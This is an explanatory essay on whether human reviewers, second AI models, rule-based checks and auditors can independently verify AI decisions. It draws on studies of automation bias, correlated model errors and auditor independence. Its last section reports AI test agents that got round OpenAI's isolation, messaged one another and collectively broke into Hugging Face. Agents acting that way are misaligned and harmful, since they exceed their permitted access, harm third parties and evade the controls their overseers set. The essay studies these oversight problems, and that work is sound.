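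Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 of these cases, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant were right about the average requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They relied on some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Unaided students got the date of the last payment right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%.

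Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, these students had a link to the evidence for each claim, so a student who doubted a date could open the page and read it. This supports the demand that outputs be verifiable and suggests that easy access to evidence can make up for some of the independence people lose by seeing the system's answer.

However, the assistant bases its answer on at most ten pages per step, and the files average 55 pages. If it misses the page that undermines a claim, a student who reads only the linked passages will miss it too. The study had too few defective cases to measure this. For example, only six cases had gaps in the proof of who owned the debt, and both groups found half of them.

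### Medicines and fingerprints

Hospitals found long before AI that a second person does not necessarily provide an independent check. The earlier figures on nurses' double checks come from Westbrook and colleagues (2021), *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, in which observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. For 3,296 of those, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose. Only 36 received an independent check, and the other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

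The required checks did not significantly reduce errors, which is strong evidence that prompted checks achieve little. There were only 36 independent checks, far too few to tell whether they achieve more. But when nurses chose to double-check a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have taken more care over a check they considered worthwhile, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful in general.

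Research on fingerprint examiners provides better evidence about what a separate second look can do. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744, so that many people examined every pair without seeing anyone else's answer. Five examiners declared a match between prints from different people, an error rate of 0.1%. Examiners wrongly ruled out true matches much more often, at an overall rate of 7.5%, and 85% of them did so at least once.

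The researchers could therefore work out that a second, separate examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the wrongful exclusions. It would have missed the rest presumably because some pairs were hard for many examiners. Still, the result shows how well a check can work when the second person does not know the first person's conclusion.

Reviewers who know the first examiner's conclusion can confirm a mistake, as happened at the FBI in 2004. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through its database, which returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues who knew this conclusion confirmed it, and so did a court-appointed outside expert. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified the print as another man's.

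The US Justice Department's inspector general (2006), in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards. After looking at Mayfield's clear print, they began to see its details in the blurred one from the bag. The review also noted that a search through millions of prints is likely to turn up some confusingly similar ones. An expert from outside the FBI could not correct for that, because he was comparing the same two unusually similar prints.

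### Witnesses and faces chosen by an algorithm

Police use of facial recognition has the same problem. The software compares a picture of the culprit, often a still from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit's photograph is not in the collection, the closest match will be an innocent person who looks like him. Police then often put the matched person's photograph in a line-up with five others and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the person the software matched, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence.

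The value of a witness's identification depends on the same ratio as the value of a second expert's agreement. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police found him by something other than his looks. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up, it rises to 86%. But if the innocent suspect is there because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance of guilt rises to 55%.

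A witness can be honest and unaware of the algorithm and still identify the wrong person, because the software has searched for the same resemblance to the culprit that she relies on. The EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm certain biometric matches has a similar limit, since two careful people can both mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, 2020) describes the first American case of a wrongful arrest after a face search to attract wide attention. Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the search led them to Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph. They showed a line-up of six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him at home in front of his family. Like the software,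 the contractor had compared the shop's footage with Williams's face, so she had no independent way to discover its mistake.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. After a face search, the victim had picked her from a line-up that used a photograph taken about eight years earlier. He had witnessed the crime, so his identification carried more weight than the contractor's, but Woodruff was in the line-up because the search had found that she resembled the culprit. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later.

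New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman picked him from a photo line-up, the New York Times reported that August. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him about 12 miles away. His height, weight and location were useful evidence because the software had not used them to select him.

By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct arrests the technology has led to, but they show that police treated a line-up as confirmation when it came close to repeating the match. In 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams and agreed that its police must have evidence beyond a face match connecting a suspect to the crime before they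 hold a line-up. That evidence would also make the witness's choice more informative.

### Answering first

Blind review, or having the reviewer answer first, is the obvious way to keep the reviewer independent of the system's answer. The best recent medical trial of this idea does not show that it improves the final decision. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise what they had written.

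Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored significantly better, by 8.9%. That group was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

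This result makes sense because the AI scored an average of 87% on its own, so a physician drawn towards its answer usually moved in the right direction. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their trial measured accuracy with good advice, whereas the trial in Pakistan measured what happens with bad advice. An institution needs to know both, and how often its own system gives good and bad advice.

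Among the physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis but fell in 12, where the physician gave up a better independent judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a similar pattern among trainee radiologists who read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Agarwal and colleagues also tried showing the AI's predictions only after an unaided reading, and found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

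So answering before seeing the system's recommendation protects the official's first judgement, but not necessarily the final one. To benefit from this practice, an institution needs a rule for disagreements. The benefits agency could record the official's first answer and, whenever it differs from the system's, send the claim to a colleague without revealing which answer came from the system. The agency would also learn how often the official and the system are each right, which it cannot learn from officials who have already seen the recommendation.

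The system also has to analyse the case before it sees the reviewer's answer. In the medical trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing the two. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where the AI went first, the figure was 3%. The physicians' answers had apparently influenced the AI's, so its agreement would have reassured them for no good reason. Developers could easily prevent this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

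Blind review of every claim would take the agency the same 2,500 hours as checking them all from the documents. The agency could save time by hiding only the system's findings on the facts that decide a claim. For example, the official could enter the claimant's monthly income before seeing the system's figure. If that took a minute per claim, it would add up to about 167 hours and would catch misread payslips, but not misapplied rules.

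Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt people's habit of accepting an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. An office that adopts such a design should therefore expect complaints and judge the design by the errors people catch.

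Warnings about particular cases are less of a burden. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show how much the traffic light contributed.

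### Practice, planted errors and time

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as test them. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of passengers' bags for this reason. If the agency's system were wrong on only 50 of 10,000 claims, adding 200 planted errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 0.5% to 2.5%. The official would have more errors to find and would learn promptly when she missed a planted one. However, she would spend time on false problems, and the agency would need a safeguard to ensure that no claimant receives a letter based on one.

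However, the agency cannot use planted errors to measure how much the system's answer influences her. If testers alter the recommendation on her screen, the planted error influences her just as a real one would. She may miss both equally often, which would give a coincident-failure ratio of 1 however strong the influence is. To measure the influence, the agency has to compare how often she reaches the wrong answer when she sees the recommendation and when she doesn't, as the brain-scan study did.

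The agency would learn this from the claims it sets aside for unaided practice. There is some evidence that people who always work with AI need such practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without the software, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, but the precaution takes little effort.

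None of these remedies helps a reviewer who has no time to use them. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have an average of four minutes per debt case to check more than a dozen requirements. Research assistants working for Worledge and colleagues took about 14 minutes per case to apply the same requirements carefully. The court handles up to 30,000 of these cases a year, so careful review would take up to about 7,000 hours, compared with about 2,000 at the current pace.

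The shorter time has consequences for defendants. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment. The court granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough that it should have refused them. In the researchers' experiment, law students without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. The students had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had a checklist that the court does not normally use, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference.

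## Whether one AI system can independently check another

Los Angeles court attorneys have four minutes per debt case because people do the checking and there are too few of them. A second AI system could read every page of every file. If the fictional benefits agency bought one, it could check all 10,000 claims from the original documents without using 2,500 hours of officials' time. That would remove the main practical objection to verifying every decision.

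According to Ghanem, the most serious objection to requiring human oversight is that one AI system might independently check another. A check must be independent to avoid shared errors, but that does not mean a human must carry it out. As evidence that machines can find serious faults alone, Ghanem cites a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted in software.

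People share blind spots too, as the students in the 1986 experiment did. Ghanem accepts this, but expects a person and a model to have fewer errors in common than two models, because they learn in different ways from different material. For example, images altered to deceive image classifiers have little effect on people unless shown very briefly. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured it for most tasks, and a reviewer who reads the machine's answer first may lose the advantage. The agency should therefore ask which available checker, human or machine, misses the fewest of the errors the agency's system makes.

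### What two systems may share

Ghanem lists six things that an AI system and its checker can share to varying degrees. The last column gives examples for the agency.

| What they share | Error they tend to have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same ideas of what is normal, and the same corrupted examples | Both learned from payslips on which the largest figure is the monthly wage, so both mistake a bonus for it |
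| Model lineage, such as a common base model | Nearly identical mistakes | Both read a smudged 0 as a 9 |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same habits, and a preference for answers like their own | Both favour a confident summary over a hesitant one |
| Tools and prompts | One faulty setting or hidden instruction affects both | Both get their text from a scanner that skipped page 14 |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns and overlook cases that only look typical | Both treat an unusual contract as an ordinary one |
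| Standard they check against | A mistake in the standard passes every check | Both apply last year's income limit |

Buying the checker from another company changes the training procedure and perhaps the lineage, but the two companies may have trained their models on much the same public text. Ghanem cites a study in which nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors.

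Company names don't reliably show whether two models share a lineage. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller American company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

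### How often models make the same mistake

That pair is unusual, but some similarity is normal. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

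Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors tend to be the same. Suppose two models read a payslip independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Both will give the right figure 49% of the time. If their wrong readings are spread evenly over ten figures, they will give the same wrong figure only 0.9% of the time, so they are right in 98% of the cases where they agree. If every wrong reading is €1,900, they will agree on it 9% of the time, and they are right in only 84% of the cases where they agree. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves more generally, for repeated answers, that a strong but wrong consensus can arise only if the errors concentrate on one wrong answer.

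Different AI models sometimes make the same mistakes, which makes them less independent as checks on one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

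When a system can only recommend paying or refusing, two systems that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

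Two independent systems that are each right on 90% of claims would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of claims. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.)

Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend.

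They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism and explain how it arises when a judge uses its own answers as the key. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, and it can't credit a better model for correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong.

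A single similarity score can hide the errors an agency cares about most. For example, the agency's two systems might rarely agree on a wrongful payment but often agree on a wrongful refusal. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats scores like Goel's as a preliminary screen and recommends measuring shared errors separately for good and bad cases, using decisions whose right answers are known.

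When models share errors, a good applicant whom one employer's model underrates also can't rely on the next employer's model to correct the mistake. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers used randomly chosen language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would have excluded only about 0.3%. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuited to the job, so 20% is not an error rate.

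### Programs written by coding agents

Models also share mistakes when they write programs, not just when they answer multiple-choice questions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original missile-defence specification to agents using 23 models and asked each for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-case entrance test. On a million further cases, 27 of these programs never failed, but there were 429 cases on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

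Most of the faulty programs got the same geometry problem wrong, which was deciding whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 is large enough. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

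Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all failed on about 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that in nearly all of them at least two of the three programs had the same fault.

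The experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for more creative solutions made almost no difference. Even the best pair of models was less reliable (97%) than the best single model (98%).

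Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. So a count of shared failures can make programs look more diverse than they are.

Unlike Goel and Kim, they found that the stronger models' errors were less alike. This may be because weaker models repeat simple mistakes that stronger ones avoid. For example, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow in the same way. A multiple-choice question, by contrast, gives every model the same plausible wrong answer. Whether shared errors increase with capability probably depends on the task, so an agency can't tell from how advanced two systems are whether they are independent.

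### Current models as reviewers

Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of work by AI agents. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. How close this is to independence depends on how often the checkers were wrong. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both made, independent checkers that were each wrong in 20% of cases would overlap by 11%, and those wrong in 30% would overlap by 18%.

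Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from using two different models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether Claude is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. The Claude reviews survive only as transcribed records, without the model's raw output, and Song discarded one set of doubtful origin.

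A checker needs to be able to find errors as well as be independent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was a fairly weak checker and could not identify errors in answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three came from different companies. An agency that bought a cheap checker from a second vendor might therefore learn very little from it.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models to answer questions about medical images and then to check answers, including their own, in a fresh session. The checkers accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Even when checkers weren't told which model had written an answer, the odds that they accepted a wrong one were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if it was their own. At those odds, a checker that accepted half of another model's errors would accept between about 70% and 90%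 of its own.

Hiding the first answer helps keep a human reviewer independent, but it did much less for these models. When they answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Seeing the first answer can't have been the main cause, since the same model, given the same image, failed in the same way. Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. Their method compares the original answer with a rival one, works out what visible detail would distinguish them, and asks the model to report that detail without showing it either answer. With this method, the rate at which checkers accepted wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer.

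The models were fairly small, so their 71% is a poor guide to how the best current systems would perform. But the method would suit the agency. It could ask a second model for the amount and pay period on page 14 and compare them with the system's figures, rather than ask whether a refusal is correct. If the second model misread payslips in the same way, the comparison would not expose the error. To catch such errors, the agency needs evidence from another source.

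### Checks that follow fixed rules

A deterministic checker follows a fixed procedure, so the same input always gives the same result. It does not rely on a learned sense of what looks right. It might look up an employer's report in a database, apply an income limit, or test whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks the signals that can verify a result. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run a program and by physical experiments, while human judgement and a model's own opinion are in the lowest group. The survey describes successful systems in which a language model proposes a mathematical construction as a program and a separate procedure runs it and scores the result. The model can propose thousands of bad ideas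 without any passing as a discovery. By contrast, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

At the agency, a program that recalculates each entitlement from the system's income figure would catch misapplied rules. It would miss a misread payslip, as would the official who sees only the summary. A program that compares the income figure with what the employer reported to the tax office would catch that error. So even a check that follows a fixed procedure needs at least some information from another source to be independent of the system.

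Ghanem sees the weakness of deterministic tools as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence, since they detect only the faults that someone has specified. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, but the proof assumes that the hardware and some of the surrounding software work correctly. The agency could specify that an income must match the employer's report, but it could not write a comparable rule for whether someone's hardship is grave enough for a discretionary payment.

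A check can also confirm that software follows a rule correctly when the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the income limit for a benefit is €1,500 a month, and the software calculates monthly income by dividing the past year's earnings by twelve. A claimant who earned €2,000 a month for eleven months and then lost her job has an average of €1,833, so the software refuses her, although she now earns nothing. A second program that applied the same rule would agree, and a formal proof could confirm that the division is correct.

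### What remains for people

Ghanem argues that even with good machine checks, people must still decide what the system is for, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it. None of this requires them to approve each decision.

The refused claimant's case shows why someone must have authority over the specification. A model could search the files for people whom the averaging rule treats oddly, and could even propose a better rule, but it is up to those responsible for the benefit to decide whether income should mean last year's average or this month's pay. Ghanem is arguing about who is entitled to decide, and accepts that they may decide badly. Ghanem cites as evidence that the coding agents' shared failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. This only partly supports the argument, because the agents' main mistake was about geometry, and correcting it required no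 decision about what the program was for.

Verification tests outputs against a standard, so deciding what a system is for, which sets that standard, is not itself verification. People can still check whether the standard serves its purpose. For example, they can apply the averaging rule to a range of real claimants and see whether it refuses people the benefit was meant to help. This system-level check would have helped the claimant more than any number of checks on the arithmetic.

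An official can accept responsibility for an AI system's refusal of a claim without opening the file, so accepting responsibility isn't verification. To justify the refusal to the claimant, however, the official needs evidence, and a second AI system could help by finding the relevant payslip and pointing out any discrepancy. If it found none, the official would still need access to the payslip, because both systems could have misread it.

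Deciding when to stop the system depends on verification. Ghanem is concerned that an attacker could corrupt something all the models share, such as their training data, and so compromise every check that relies on them. A simple program outside those models could stop all refusals if their number doubled overnight, but it would miss a fault that wrongly refused a few dozen people each month. To catch that fault, the agency would need someone to reassess a sample of claims from the original documents rather than the models' reports.

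These three functions are the minimum that Ghanem would leave to people. Ghanem would also have a person approve each action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo, if there is time for a proper review. That person should form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. A refusal that costs someone their rent money seems to meet these conditions, even if a second AI system has already checked it. The agency could let software pay undisputed claims on its own if the income figures match the employers' reports and the agency can recover any mistaken payments without hardship to the claimants.

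## Organisational independence: who the checker answers to

Suppose an official at the fictional benefits agency reassesses a sample of claims from the original documents and finds that the system often wrongly refuses people with two jobs. Her check has error independence because it doesn't share the system's errors. But she lacks organisational independence if her manager, who has promised the minister that the system works, makes her leave the finding out of her report. Her check then won't help the people who were wrongly refused.

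Engineers' standard account of this kind of independence is in IEEE 1012, a professional engineering association's standard for testing software and other systems. As Ghanem summarises it, a checker can be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, and only an organisation with all three kinds of independence carries out "independent verification and validation". IEEE (2012) put the definition in an annex marked "informative", which means it is guidance rather than a requirement. The US National Academies, in a chapter on the subject, call independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of checking and define it as the checkers' freedom to work without interference or restraint.

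### How each kind can fail

Suppose the agency hires a testing firm to check 1,000 of the system's decisions.

Technical independence means the firm does its own analysis with its own people and tools. If the firm lacks only this kind of independence, it can still choose which claims to examine and has a secure budget, but it gets the text of each payslip from the agency's document reader. When the document reader misreads €1,090 as €1,900, the firm applies the income limit to the wrong figure and confirms the refusal.

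Managerial independence means the firm decides what to test and how. Without it, even a well-funded firm with excellent tools may have to follow the agency's instruction to examine only payments, because the minister worries about overpayments. Its report could be accurate but omit wrongful refusals.

Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the firm's budget. Suppose the manager of the AI project controls it and cuts the test from 1,000 claims to 200 when the project falls behind schedule. A fault that affects one claim in 200 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 random claims, compared with less than 1% in 1,000. The National Academies chapter recommends more checking when software changes are large, deadlines are critical and errors would be costly, but warns that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to do less.

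A firm can also lose its independence. If the agency pays the firm to repair the faults it found, the firm will then have to check its own repairs. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, would rule this out because it requires independence from the development team at every stage from the first requirements to maintenance.

### Freedom to report

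Finding a fault is only the first step towards correcting it:

P(fault corrected) = P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(corrected, if reported)

An auditor who finds 80% of serious faults but reports only half of the faults found protects claimants no better than one who finds 40% and reports them all.

Withheld findings also make a clean report less informative. Suppose one system in five has a serious fault, and the auditor finds such faults 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor reports everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 5%. If the auditor withholds half of what they find, a clean report lowers it only to about 13%, and if they withhold everything, it stays at 20%. All three reports would look the same, so readers need to know the terms on which the auditor worked.

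There is good evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired affect what they report. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

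### Two firms and one model

An honest auditor with a secure budget and no outside pressure can still repeat the system's mistakes. Suppose the agency's system is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 claims, and the outside auditor's software, built on the same language model, makes the same mistake on 45 of them. The auditor would report 5 errors, a rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

Ghanem argues that two organisations can be independent in all three of IEEE 1012's senses and still share blind spots, because they use the same model or closely related ones. An auditor that licenses the same model as the firm it audits doesn't seem technically independent, since it hasn't brought its own tools. Ghanem's argument is more convincing when the two companies have trained separate models on much the same text, because few people would call those the same tool.

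So an agency has to ask whether the auditor would notice the system's errors and whether the auditor could report them without being penalised. Answering the first question requires testing the auditor on cases with known answers, and a contract can settle much of the second in advance.

### Four questions about a checker

Checkers differ in who pays them, who gives them access, who may publish their findings, and who can stop the system. The table shows typical arrangements, though a law or contract could change most of them.

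| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own reviewer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | Managers; the reviewer can reject single outputs |
| Internal review board | The company | The company | The company | The board, if its rules allow it |
| Paid outside auditor | The client | The client | Whoever the contract names | The client |
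| Evaluator embedded in a laboratory | Ideally someone other than the laboratory | The laboratory | The evaluator, within agreed limits | The laboratory |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The laboratory, unless a law compels it | The institute or its ministry | A regulator, if a law gives it the power |

The reviewer at the benefits agency has the least independence but probably the best access, because she works with the files every day. A public institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't need a developer's money and can withstand a dispute with one. But it belongs to a government department, and a government that hopes a developer will build a data centre in the country has a reason to prefer a mild report. If no law requires the developer to grant access, the institute also has to stay on good enough terms with it to get the next model.

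It is safer for evaluators to report directly to someone outside the development team who can stop the system, and to be free to publish if that person does nothing, than to have the power to stop it themselves. The last column may suggest giving them that power, which would save time in an emergency. But it would also make them partly responsible for running the system, and they would later have to judge their own decisions to let it continue.

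### The White House Accord and the state bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

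1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls too.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Two of the Accord's four layers use the word "independent" without defining it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor and decide what the tests cover, and none of the layers commits it to publishing the results.

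The fourth layer is still better than an auditor who reports to the engineers. American stock exchanges generally count directors as independent if they have no job at the company or other significant tie to it. Such directors have less reason than the head of engineering to hide a fault in the controls. But they still have a duty to the company, which loses money if a finding delays a profitable model by six months.

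Californian legislators have considered rules for AI auditors. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. These organisations would have needed both the state's approval and the developers' business, and a developer who mainly wants legal protection will look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency that takes reports of auditor misconduct. Auditors would then answer to the agency as well as the client, even if the client still paid them.

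The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with transparency bills in California and New York. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported all three, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants rules modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Accord, by contrast, leaves the decision to stop a system to the companies.

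### The investigation of the July attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the company had also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

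METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed a list of seven questions with them. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others.

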